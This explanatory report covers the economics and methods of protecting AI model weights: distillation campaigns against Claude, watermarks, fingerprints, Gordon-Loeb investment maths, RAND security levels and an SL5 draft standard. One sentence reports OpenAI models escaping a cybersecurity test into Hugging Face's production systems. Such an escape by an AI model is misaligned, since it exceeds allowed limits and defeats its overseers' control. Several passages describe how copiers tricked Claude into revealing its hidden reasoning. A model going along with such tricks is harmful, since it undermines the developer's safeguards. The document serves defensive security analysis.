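In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million more exchanges, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Anthropic named seven companies and raised the figure for Alibaba (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026).

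| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
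| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies mostly used proxy services that resell access. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers to those customers as their own model's, and kept exchanges for training. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors.

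Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said six companies, including StepFun, had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, and called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development.

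China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* in February. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

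The evidence that large campaigns took place is fairly strong. Anthropic has the logs, and says it matched accounts to companies through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. But outsiders can't check those logs, and Anthropic is a competitor that also uses the campaigns to argue for export controls. The dates in the agencies' account also conflict. The agencies state that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The agencies also suggest that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they present no direct evidence of state direction.

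### How much capability was transferred?

Nobody has published an independent measurement of how much the harvested answers improved the accused companies' models. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures. A proper measurement would require training the same model with and without the harvested answers, and only the accused companies could do that.

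In 2025, DeepSeek trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model. The resulting model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. The same base model scored 47% when trained by trial and error without R1's answers. This was close to a best case for copying, because DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning. In an earlier study by Gudibande and colleagues (2023), models trained on ChatGPT's answers learned its style well enough to impress human raters, but improved little on tasks that the collected answers didn't cover.

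The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much capability was transferred. Alibaba's reported total is almost 190 times the size of DeepSeek's training set, but many of those exchanges may be repetitive, incomplete or part of ordinary programming work. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The models may still be good enough to win customers in the meantime.

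### Hiding scores and reasoning

Withholding output scores works well against attacks that recover the final layer. Without log-probabilities, the best method that Carlini and colleagues tested needed 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25, and preventing users from adjusting scores blocks all the versions they tried. But honest developers also lose a way to judge the model's confidence and control its wording. If the bank returned only "accept" or "refuse", its customers couldn't choose their own threshold or send the most suspicious payments to a human first. Distillation of a language model would barely be affected, because it needs only the text.

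Hiding the reasoning addresses distillation more directly. Claude returns a summary of its reasoning and a coded reference that the service can later use to look up the full version. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Alibaba added an instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning in the answer. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, then built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

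Anthropic has since stopped new API accounts from editing the messages that come before Claude's reasoning, which also restricts developers who have legitimate reasons to edit a conversation. Customers who get a strange answer have only a summary of the reasoning to help them work out why.

### Limits on accounts

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. A limit of 100 a day per account would have forced it to use about 30,000 accounts. That would be inconvenient but feasible, since Anthropic found a single proxy network running more than 20,000. The same limit would be a serious problem for an honest programmer whose AI agent sends hundreds of requests a day.

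Identity checks raise the cost further, but *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that supplies foreign phone numbers and false documents. If those fail, agents travel to low-income countries and pay people to complete the checks in person. Resold access can cost 70% to 90% less than the official price, partly because the resellers also sell their customers' conversations as training data. A laboratory can buy those conversations without having an account. The checks also force honest users to hand over identity documents or lose access.

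Blocking has had some success, though it can shift copying to other models. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to two models it judged easier to exploit, an older Claude model and one from another American company.

The agencies also recommend subtly worsening the answers given to suspected copiers, without telling them. This could do more damage than a ban, because the copier may train on bad data before noticing. But even a good detector would often flag honest customers. Suppose 1% of 100,000 heavy users are copiers, and the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 copiers and 990 honest customers, who would get worse answers without knowing why.

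### Watermarks that survive distillation

A watermark may provide evidence after copying has happened, though it can't prevent the copying. In a common design, the owner uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to mark half of the vocabulary as "green" before the model picks each token, then makes the model slightly more likely to pick a green one. In 400 tokens of ordinary text, about 200 should be green, with a standard deviation of 10. Chance would produce 240 or more in roughly one of 30,000 such texts.

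A student trained on watermarked answers picks up a weaker version of the same preference. If 52% of its tokens are green, 400 tokens are too few to reveal the preference, but 40,000 would contain about 800 more green tokens than expected. Chance alone typically shifts that count by only 100. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested this with access to the suspect model and could detect the watermark when only 5% of the training text carried it.

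A determined copier can remove the inherited watermark. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) did so either by paraphrasing the answers before training or by correcting the student's word choices afterwards. The second method kept most of what the student had learned. Watermarks are also weaker in computer code, where the model often has only one sensible next token, and coding is one of the main skills these campaigns targeted. Finding a watermark doesn't prove fraud, because a company may have collected watermarked answers that other people posted online.

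Watermarks seem to do very little harm to honest users. In 2024, Google compared nearly 20 million Gemini responses with and without its watermark and found no meaningful difference in users' ratings.

### Fingerprints as proof of ownership

A fingerprint is a behaviour that only the owner's model should have. Xu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to give a particular answer to a secret prompt, and the behaviour survived further training on other data. An owner could use this to identify a stolen copy of the weights behind a competitor's service. It is much less useful against distillation, because the student model doesn't learn the secret answer unless the copier happens to use the secret prompt.

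The bank could spread its fingerprint more widely by giving odd scores to a few unusual types of payment, such as purchases of a certain amount from florists at four in the morning. If an unrelated model had a 5% chance of sharing each of five odd scores, and these chances were independent, the chance of it sharing all five would be about one in 3 million. These types of payment have to be common enough to appear in the copier's data, so the bank will wrongly refuse some honest customers' payments.

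A dishonest owner can abuse fingerprints by searching for inputs on which a competitor's model already gives the desired answers, then claiming to have planted them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that such false claims worked against many published schemes. The bank should therefore deposit a hash of its test payments and expected scores with a third party before it sells access. A match is then evidence of copying, but the bank still has to show that the copying broke a contract or the law.

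### What this means for spending on secrecy

None of these defences stops a patient copier completely, so a perfectly encrypted model that answers questions still gives away part of its value. That puts a ceiling on what secrecy of the weights is worth. If a competitor would turn to distillation whenever it can't steal the file, then:

value of secrecy ≈ reduction in the chance of theft × (loss from stolen weights − loss from a distilled copy)

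Suppose the bank would lose €10 million if a rival stole its weights and €6 million if the rival trained a substitute on the model's answers instead. If a rival who fails to steal the weights would train a substitute, preventing the theft saves €4 million. A security system that cuts the chance of theft from 20% to 5% is then worth 15% of €4 million, or €600,000. An estimate that ignored distillation would value the system at €1.5 million.

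Keeping weights secret protects more when a distilled copy would be much worse than the original, or when the owner mainly fears misuse. Someone with the weights gets all of the model's abilities at once, can train away its safeguards, and can generate unlimited data for distillation without being banned. Distillation hardly reduces the value of secrecy for a model that few people can query. Anthropic reported no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public, so keeping that model's weights secret remains nearly as valuable as it would be if distillation were impossible.

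## How do organisations decide how much protection to buy?

An owner should keep buying protection until the next dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss. For a bank's fraud model, that mostly means managing keys carefully and limiting who can use them. A leading AI laboratory can justify spending far more, partly because other people would suffer much of the harm from a theft. Experts disagree about whether any budget would keep out a determined state.

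### The Gordon-Loeb model

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two American accounting professors, published the standard model of this decision in 2002. In the notation of Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System via a Stepwise Extension*, an owner chooses the amount of spending, z, that maximises:

(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

Here v is the chance of a loss without extra spending, L is the size of the loss, and S(z, v) is the chance that remains after spending z. The first part of the formula is the expected loss that the spending prevents. Subtracting z gives the net benefit.

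Suppose there is a 10% chance this year that someone steals the bank's fraud model, and the theft would cost $20 million. The expected loss is then $2 million. Suppose also that spending reduces the chance as follows:

S = v / (0.00001z + 1)

With this formula, the first $100,000 halves the chance of theft, and each further $100,000 helps less.

| Total spending | Chance of theft | Expected loss | Saved by the last $100,000 |
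|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $2,000,000 | |
| $100,000 | 5% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $200,000 | 3.3% | $667,000 | $333,000 |
| $300,000 | 2.5% | $500,000 | $167,000 |
| $400,000 | 2% | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| $500,000 | 1.7% | $333,000 | $67,000 |

The fourth $100,000 only breaks even, so the best amount lies somewhere between $300,000 and $400,000. To find it, the bank sets the saving from one more dollar equal to one dollar:

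0.00001 × $2,000,000 / (0.00001z + 1)² = 1

This gives (0.00001z + 1)² = 20, so z is about $347,000. The chance of theft falls to 2.2%. The bank's spending and its remaining expected loss total about $794,000, compared with $2 million if it does nothing.

L is the hardest number to estimate. In SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, two contributors to RAND's work on model weights say that a thief could study a stolen fraud model to learn how to get past it. L should therefore include the extra fraud as well as lost sales, but not any damage that distillation would cause anyway. If a distilled copy would cost the bank $12 million, stealing the weights adds only $8 million, and the best amount to spend falls to about $183,000.

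### The 37% rule and its exceptions

Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad families of formulas for S, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. For the bank that ceiling is $736,000, though the best amount in the example is lower, at 17% of the expected loss.

The rule depends on how quickly returns diminish. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, used a different formula, in which b is the price of complete safety:

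S = v × (1 − z/b)ᵏ, until z reaches b

With k just above 2, the best amount to spend can approach 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one of Gordon and Loeb's technical conditions allows k to fall almost to 1, and the best amount can then approach 100%. With k that low, each dollar removes nearly as much risk as the one before, so if complete safety cost $1.9 million and the expected loss was $2 million, the bank should spend almost $1.9 million.

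Some real measures, such as a wall around a server room, fit the original model even less well because they give no protection until they are complete.

Gordon and Loeb's model also treats the probability of an attack as fixed, but real attackers respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who chooses how much to invest, and finds that the defender should generally spend substantially more than the original model suggests.

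*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains another extension, which counts harm to outsiders. Suppose fraudsters could use the stolen model to take another $30 million from other banks. For society, the loss would then be $50 million, and the best amount to spend would rise from $347,000 to about $607,000. The bank has no financial reason to spend the difference unless a law or contract makes it pay for the harm.

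*Investing in Cybersecurity* also shows why organisations shouldn't always spend the most on their weakest asset. In its example, a fictional manufacturer buys security in steps of $1 million. A $100 million database justifies $4 million of spending if the chance of a breach is 60%, but only $3 million if it is 80%, because the example assumes that early spending fixes more of the problem when security is very poor.

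Nobody knows the true formula for S, and Willemson sees no reason to assume that Gordon and Loeb's formulas describe any real threat. The $347,000 is therefore a rough guide. The bank should probably spend hundreds of thousands of dollars rather than thousands or millions, and question a vendor who wants more than 37% of the expected loss.

### Assets that date quickly

A model that will soon be outdated needs protection for less time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a $20 million model lost value that fast, a copy stolen after six months would be worth $5.5 million, and one stolen after a year would be worth $1.5 million.

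The price of using a model falls at very different rates for different tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 3-fold and 24-fold a year on two mathematics tests, and of 10-fold to 1,000-fold depending on the level of performance. All these figures track the price of using a model, which is only a loose guide to the value of keeping it secret. For language models, a better guide may be how soon a free alternative appears. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

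An owner of language models should therefore spend the most on protecting its newest and unreleased models, and relax expensive controls on older ones. The bank's model also becomes outdated as fraud patterns change, but any customer data it has memorised can stay sensitive for longer.

### RAND's five security levels

An owner can use the Gordon-Loeb model to estimate how much to spend, but not to decide what to buy. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, starts with the attackers instead. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 attack vectors, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts judged how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker. Eight were feasible only for the two strongest classes, so a company worried only about criminals can largely ignore them.

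Each class of attacker has a matching security level, and each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, access logs, a second login step | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, keys in a management system, outside security reviews | Not specified |
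| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No more than 20 people able to copy the weights, two-person approval of sensitive code | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outbound data | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

A layer counts as independent if it should hold even when all the others fail.

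The higher levels quickly become too expensive for a single small model. SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5% of all staff if that is more. If each person cost $250,000 a year, an invented figure, 24 people would cost $6 million a year, about 17 times what the bank should spend on its fraud model. In practice the same team would also guard accounts and payments, so protecting the model would have to justify only a small share of the cost.

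RAND first includes confidential computing at SL4 and sets conditions on its use. The key that encrypts the weights must never leave the TEE, which may run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. The hardware must also resist physical attack. RAND noted in 2024 that GPUs in confidential mode did not, and NVIDIA's design still excludes such attacks, so a laboratory that buys today's GPUs has to protect them with guards and locked rooms. Even so, the experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step.

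They agreed much less about the rest of SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state operation. They also disagreed about whether a laboratory must cut access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

Fixed levels can distort spending, because a company may do just enough to qualify for one. Kanai and Matsuura modelled this for a Japanese scheme that will give companies security ratings of three to five stars. Companies confirm their own three-star rating, but need an outside body to certify them for four. In the simulations, large subsidies for reaching three stars weakened the incentive to go on to four. A company that treats reaching SL2 as the goal could similarly stop there.

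### The draft standard for SL5

RAND's table of SL5 measures is a sketch, and according to the 2024 report, nobody could then achieve that level. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical team includes security engineers from AI laboratories, has begun turning the sketch into a standard. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. It is mainly for laboratories whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves.

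The design places weight enclaves inside a larger network that has no connection to the internet and is spread over one or more shielded buildings. Researchers work on the larger network, and AI models run experiments there in confined environments. Only the enclaves hold the protected weights. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that the laboratory has tested and signed. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave, though researchers who study a model's internals commonly work that way.

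In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues name several gaps in current AI chips. Blackwell GPUs rely on a TEE in the main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, so a flaw in that processor can expose the weights. They want the chip to enforce these protections itself, and to guard against an attack in which someone controlling the host runs a series of individually approved operations that together leak the weights. One possible defence is for the chip to accept operations only in an approved order. Chip makers need years to add such features, so a laboratory that waits until it needs them will be too late to influence the design.

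### Why limits on outbound data work

Both RAND and the draft standard use physical limits on outbound traffic as a backstop. An intruder who has defeated every other control still has to get the file out, and a very large file can't leave quickly through a slow connection. The draft sets no figure for the limit, but a simple calculation shows the effect:

time to copy = file size / outbound speed

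| What the thief copies | At 1 megabyte a second | At 10 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| A 1-terabyte language model | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| The same model shrunk to a quarter of its size | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| The bank's 2-gigabyte fraud model | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| 400 kilobytes of training code | Under a second | 40 seconds |

At the lower speed, the large model would probably have lost most of its commercial value before the copy was complete, and the owner would have had three years to notice the theft. The second row shows why the limit needs a safety margin. A thief inside the enclave could shrink the copy by storing each weight less precisely before sending it. The leaked Mistral model was a reduced-precision copy, and it still worked.

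The limit does little to protect small models and almost nothing to protect code. A limit of 10 kilobytes a second also doesn't stop distillation. DeepSeek trained a strong smaller model on about 800,000 examples. If each example took up 20 kilobytes, an attacker could send out the whole set at that rate in less than 19 days. Under the draft, a protected model's outputs are therefore also treated as secrets and kept on the isolated network.

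At SL4, RAND suggests capping all data that leaves a protected set-up at about 5% of the size of the weights per year, a limit that conflicts with serving the public. For a 1-terabyte model, the cap is 50 gigabytes a year, or an average of 1.6 kilobytes a second. At roughly four bytes per token, that allows about 400 tokens a second, enough to serve eight people at once at 50 tokens a second each. A laboratory could run many protected set-ups, but an intruder who controlled several could take a different part of the weights from each. RAND's experts disagreed strongly over such limits, and RAND calls for more research on where to set them.

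The problem is easier inside a laboratory, because the model can do more of its work before anything leaves. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers, or sending out only the plan for an experiment and using a weaker model outside the enclave to carry it out. Training one model across several sites is harder, because the sites exchange huge amounts of data. The draft requires anything above the limit to travel between buildings on encrypted storage devices.

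### What developers promise and what the law requires

The leading developers' public commitments in 2025 mostly did not extend to protection against states. In May, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which included limits on outbound bandwidth and two-person authorisation. These were meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or the state-backed groups most likely to target the company.

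Google DeepMind's 2025 framework tied its plans to RAND's security levels. It recommended SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research, but planned only SL2 for models that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, objects in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that SL2 would not stop criminal syndicates or insiders. Nevo also found no commitment to concrete security measures in OpenAI's framework, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism more likely.

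Outsiders know little about which security levels the laboratories have reached. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3. Thiergart thought that a few might have started on SL4 and that some were much lower. This was a personal estimate based on contact with the companies, none of which stated its level publicly at the time. The October 2026 intrusion into Anthropic's business systems did not reach any weights, which is slight evidence that keeping weights apart from office systems helps.

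The law now requires some protection, but neither the EU nor California requires developers to reach a particular RAND level. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They should also encrypt unreleased weights, restrict access to them and harden the software that uses them. The code exempts models less capable than one anyone can download, which fits the argument for relaxing controls as models age.

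California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and unauthorised changes. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. But a theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer may not have to report a theft that has had no visible effects yet.

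Existing standards for data centres fill only part of this gap. In *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, the American think tank FAI finds that most of the controls in these standards still apply, but that the standards don't define weights or checkpoints (copies saved during training) as critical data. An auditor could therefore approve a data centre without asking where the weights are.

### The bank's decision

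The costs and probabilities in the next three decisions are invented to show how an organisation can reason. A real organisation would have to supply its own figures.

The bank starts with a 10% chance of theft and a $20 million loss. It considers four measures and adds them in order:

| Measure | Cost per year | Chance of theft afterwards | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A master key with strict access rules, and few people able to use it | $120,000 | 4.5% | $1,100,000 |
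| Alerts on large downloads, and checks when staff leave | $80,000 | 3% | $300,000 |
| Confidential virtual machines for the scoring servers | $100,000 | 2.2% | $160,000 |
| A separate guarded room and a list of approved machines | $400,000 | 1.8% | $80,000 |

The bank should buy only the first three measures, for $300,000. Most of the benefit comes from controlling who can decrypt the model, which matches the public record of thefts by people who already had access. Confidential computing is worth its price here, but would not be without the first measure, because an intruder could then request the key from the key service. The bank should also sign its models, which costs little and addresses tampering, a risk this calculation leaves out.

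If the bank rents its servers, confidential computing may deserve higher priority, because the operator's staff could also steal the model. The bank still has little reason to defend against a foreign intelligence service, which could probably get in but would usually have better uses for its time than stealing a fraud model that will be out of date next year.

### The device maker's decision

Suppose a company sells a million security cameras a year, each containing the same face-recognition model. Anyone can buy a camera and take it apart, so the company should assume that someone will eventually extract the model and focus on estimating how long that will take.

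Say each month without a copycat product is worth $200,000, and the company replaces its model every year. If the model file is unprotected, a copycat would appear after about a month. With the key in a secure chip and the weights disguised, it might take seven. The six-month delay would be worth $1.2 million. If the chip adds 50 cents to each of a million cameras and the engineering costs $200,000, the total is $700,000 and the company should go ahead. At $2 a camera, the total would be $2.2 million, which is more than the delay is worth.

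The company pays for a chip in every camera, but a thief needs to break only one to steal the model. Cheap protection and frequent new models therefore suit this business better than relying on expensive protection. The company could also keep its best model on a server and ship a simpler one in the cameras, but answers would be slower and the cameras would work less well without a connection.

The company needs to assess tampering separately from theft. A thief with one camera gets one copy of the model, but an attacker who could send a false update to every camera could make them all ignore a particular face. Having each camera check a model's signature before loading it is cheap, and worth doing even if the company stops trying to keep the model secret.

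### The frontier laboratory's decision

The sums are much larger for a frontier laboratory. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. A security measure that wasted 1% of that spending would cost about $400 million a year, not counting security staff and equipment.

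Suppose a laboratory has a model whose theft would cost the company $5 billion. It compares three levels:

| Level | Cost per year, including slower research | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | $100 million | 20% |
| SL4 | $600 million | 8% |
| SL5 | $5 billion | 2% |

Moving from SL3 to SL4 costs another $500 million and prevents an expected loss of $600 million, so it is only just worth doing. Moving to SL5 costs another $4.4 billion and saves the company only $300 million, so a company that looks only at its own profits should stop at SL4.

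The answer changes if theft would also harm other people, for example because a hostile state could use the model to attack power grids. SL5 cuts the chance of theft by a further six percentage points, so it pays for itself once the total harm exceeds:

$4.4 billion / 0.06 ≈ $73 billion

Much of the disagreement about SL5 is about how much harm a stolen model could do. The price seems low to people who expect a theft to shift the balance of power between states, and far too high to those who think it would mainly help a rival sell chatbots.

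The laboratory can protect different models at different levels. It could use an isolated enclave for a model that does its AI research and serve an older model to the public at SL3.

The table sets out what the three organisations would buy, at the same invented prices, and what could still go wrong.

| Organisation | What it buys | Cost per year | Main remaining risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Strict key access, download alerts, leaver checks, confidential virtual machines | $300,000 | An authorised employee, copying through answers, features that staff remember |
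| Device maker | Secure chips, disguised weights, signed updates, a new model every year | $700,000 | One broken camera exposes that year's model |
| Frontier laboratory, on its own account | SL4 | $600 million | Top-priority state operations, undiscovered flaws in TEEs |
| Frontier laboratory, if harm to others exceeds $73 billion | SL5 for its most capable model | $5 billion | Recruited insiders, compromised hardware, ideas that staff carry in their heads |

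### Is state-proof security attainable, and worth the delay?

Nevo argues that the market will buy too little security, because a laboratory bears only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and because one that spends heavily on security while its competitors don't will fall behind. Nevo therefore wants the US government to help pay for it. Full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, but a small pilot facility could come first. In an emergency, the pilot facility could also house a model found to be dangerous only after training.

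This proposal would create an option without using it yet. The SL5 Task Force similarly wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Preparing costs money but need not slow research, since nobody has to work inside an enclave until the laboratory decides that a model needs one.

Proponents themselves describe limits that sceptics can cite. Thiergart warned in a 2025 talk that the strict compartments common in US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Government security clearances take too long. A large share of the technical staff are not US citizens, so a laboratory can't restrict the work to citizens. Few engineers want to move to a remote site. It was also unclear whether a laboratory could serve customers at all under SL5. The draft standard adds that private companies may be unable to vet staff well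 enough without government help, and that nobody can yet reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data.

Complete protection is therefore unlikely in the next few years, but much weaker protection can still benefit an owner. A defence that delays a state's theft of a model by a year removes most of the theft's commercial value if the model becomes outdated as quickly as language models have. The delay may matter even more if models start to speed up AI research, because a short lead could then grow into a long one.

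A laboratory would also be buying more than secrecy. Thiergart argues that sabotage remains a threat even when a rival's models are just as good, because damaging a competitor's training run could delay that competitor by weeks at a critical moment. Strict isolation would also help contain the laboratory's own models. The danger of models escaping became less hypothetical in 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the production systems of Hugging Face, as Channel Insider reports in *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents*.

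Building the capacity to work under SL5 conditions looks justified on current evidence, because the chips and buildings take years and the need could arise suddenly. The case for working under those conditions now is weaker, because it rests on estimates of harm that nobody can check and doing so would hinder research immediately.

### The case for publishing the weights

Some owners can avoid having to decide how much protection to buy by giving the model away. They no longer pay to keep it secret, outsiders can look for flaws, and developers may be drawn to build on it. An owner that makes its money from hardware or services may lose little by publishing. Secrecy often protects only a temporary lead, since free models catch up with the most advanced ones within about a year.

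The Hugging Face incident gave supporters of open models a new argument, because the company's security team used an open model to help respond to the intrusion. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said that closed AI had blocked essential forensic work, while an open frontier model helped contain the attack. NVIDIA has an interest in this debate, because people who run open models need chips. Still, the incident shows that defenders benefit from having a capable model they control.

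Publication is also permanent. If a laboratory later discovers that its published model can help design a weapon, it can't recall the copies, and users can train away the safeguards. A cautious laboratory could wait to publish a model until freely available ones can do the same things, because publishing it would then add little new danger.

The bank should keep its fraud model secret, because fraudsters would study it closely if it were published. The camera maker's decision is less clear. If customers choose its cameras for the lenses and the price, it could publish last year's trained model and save the cost of hiding it, though it would still need to sign the files.
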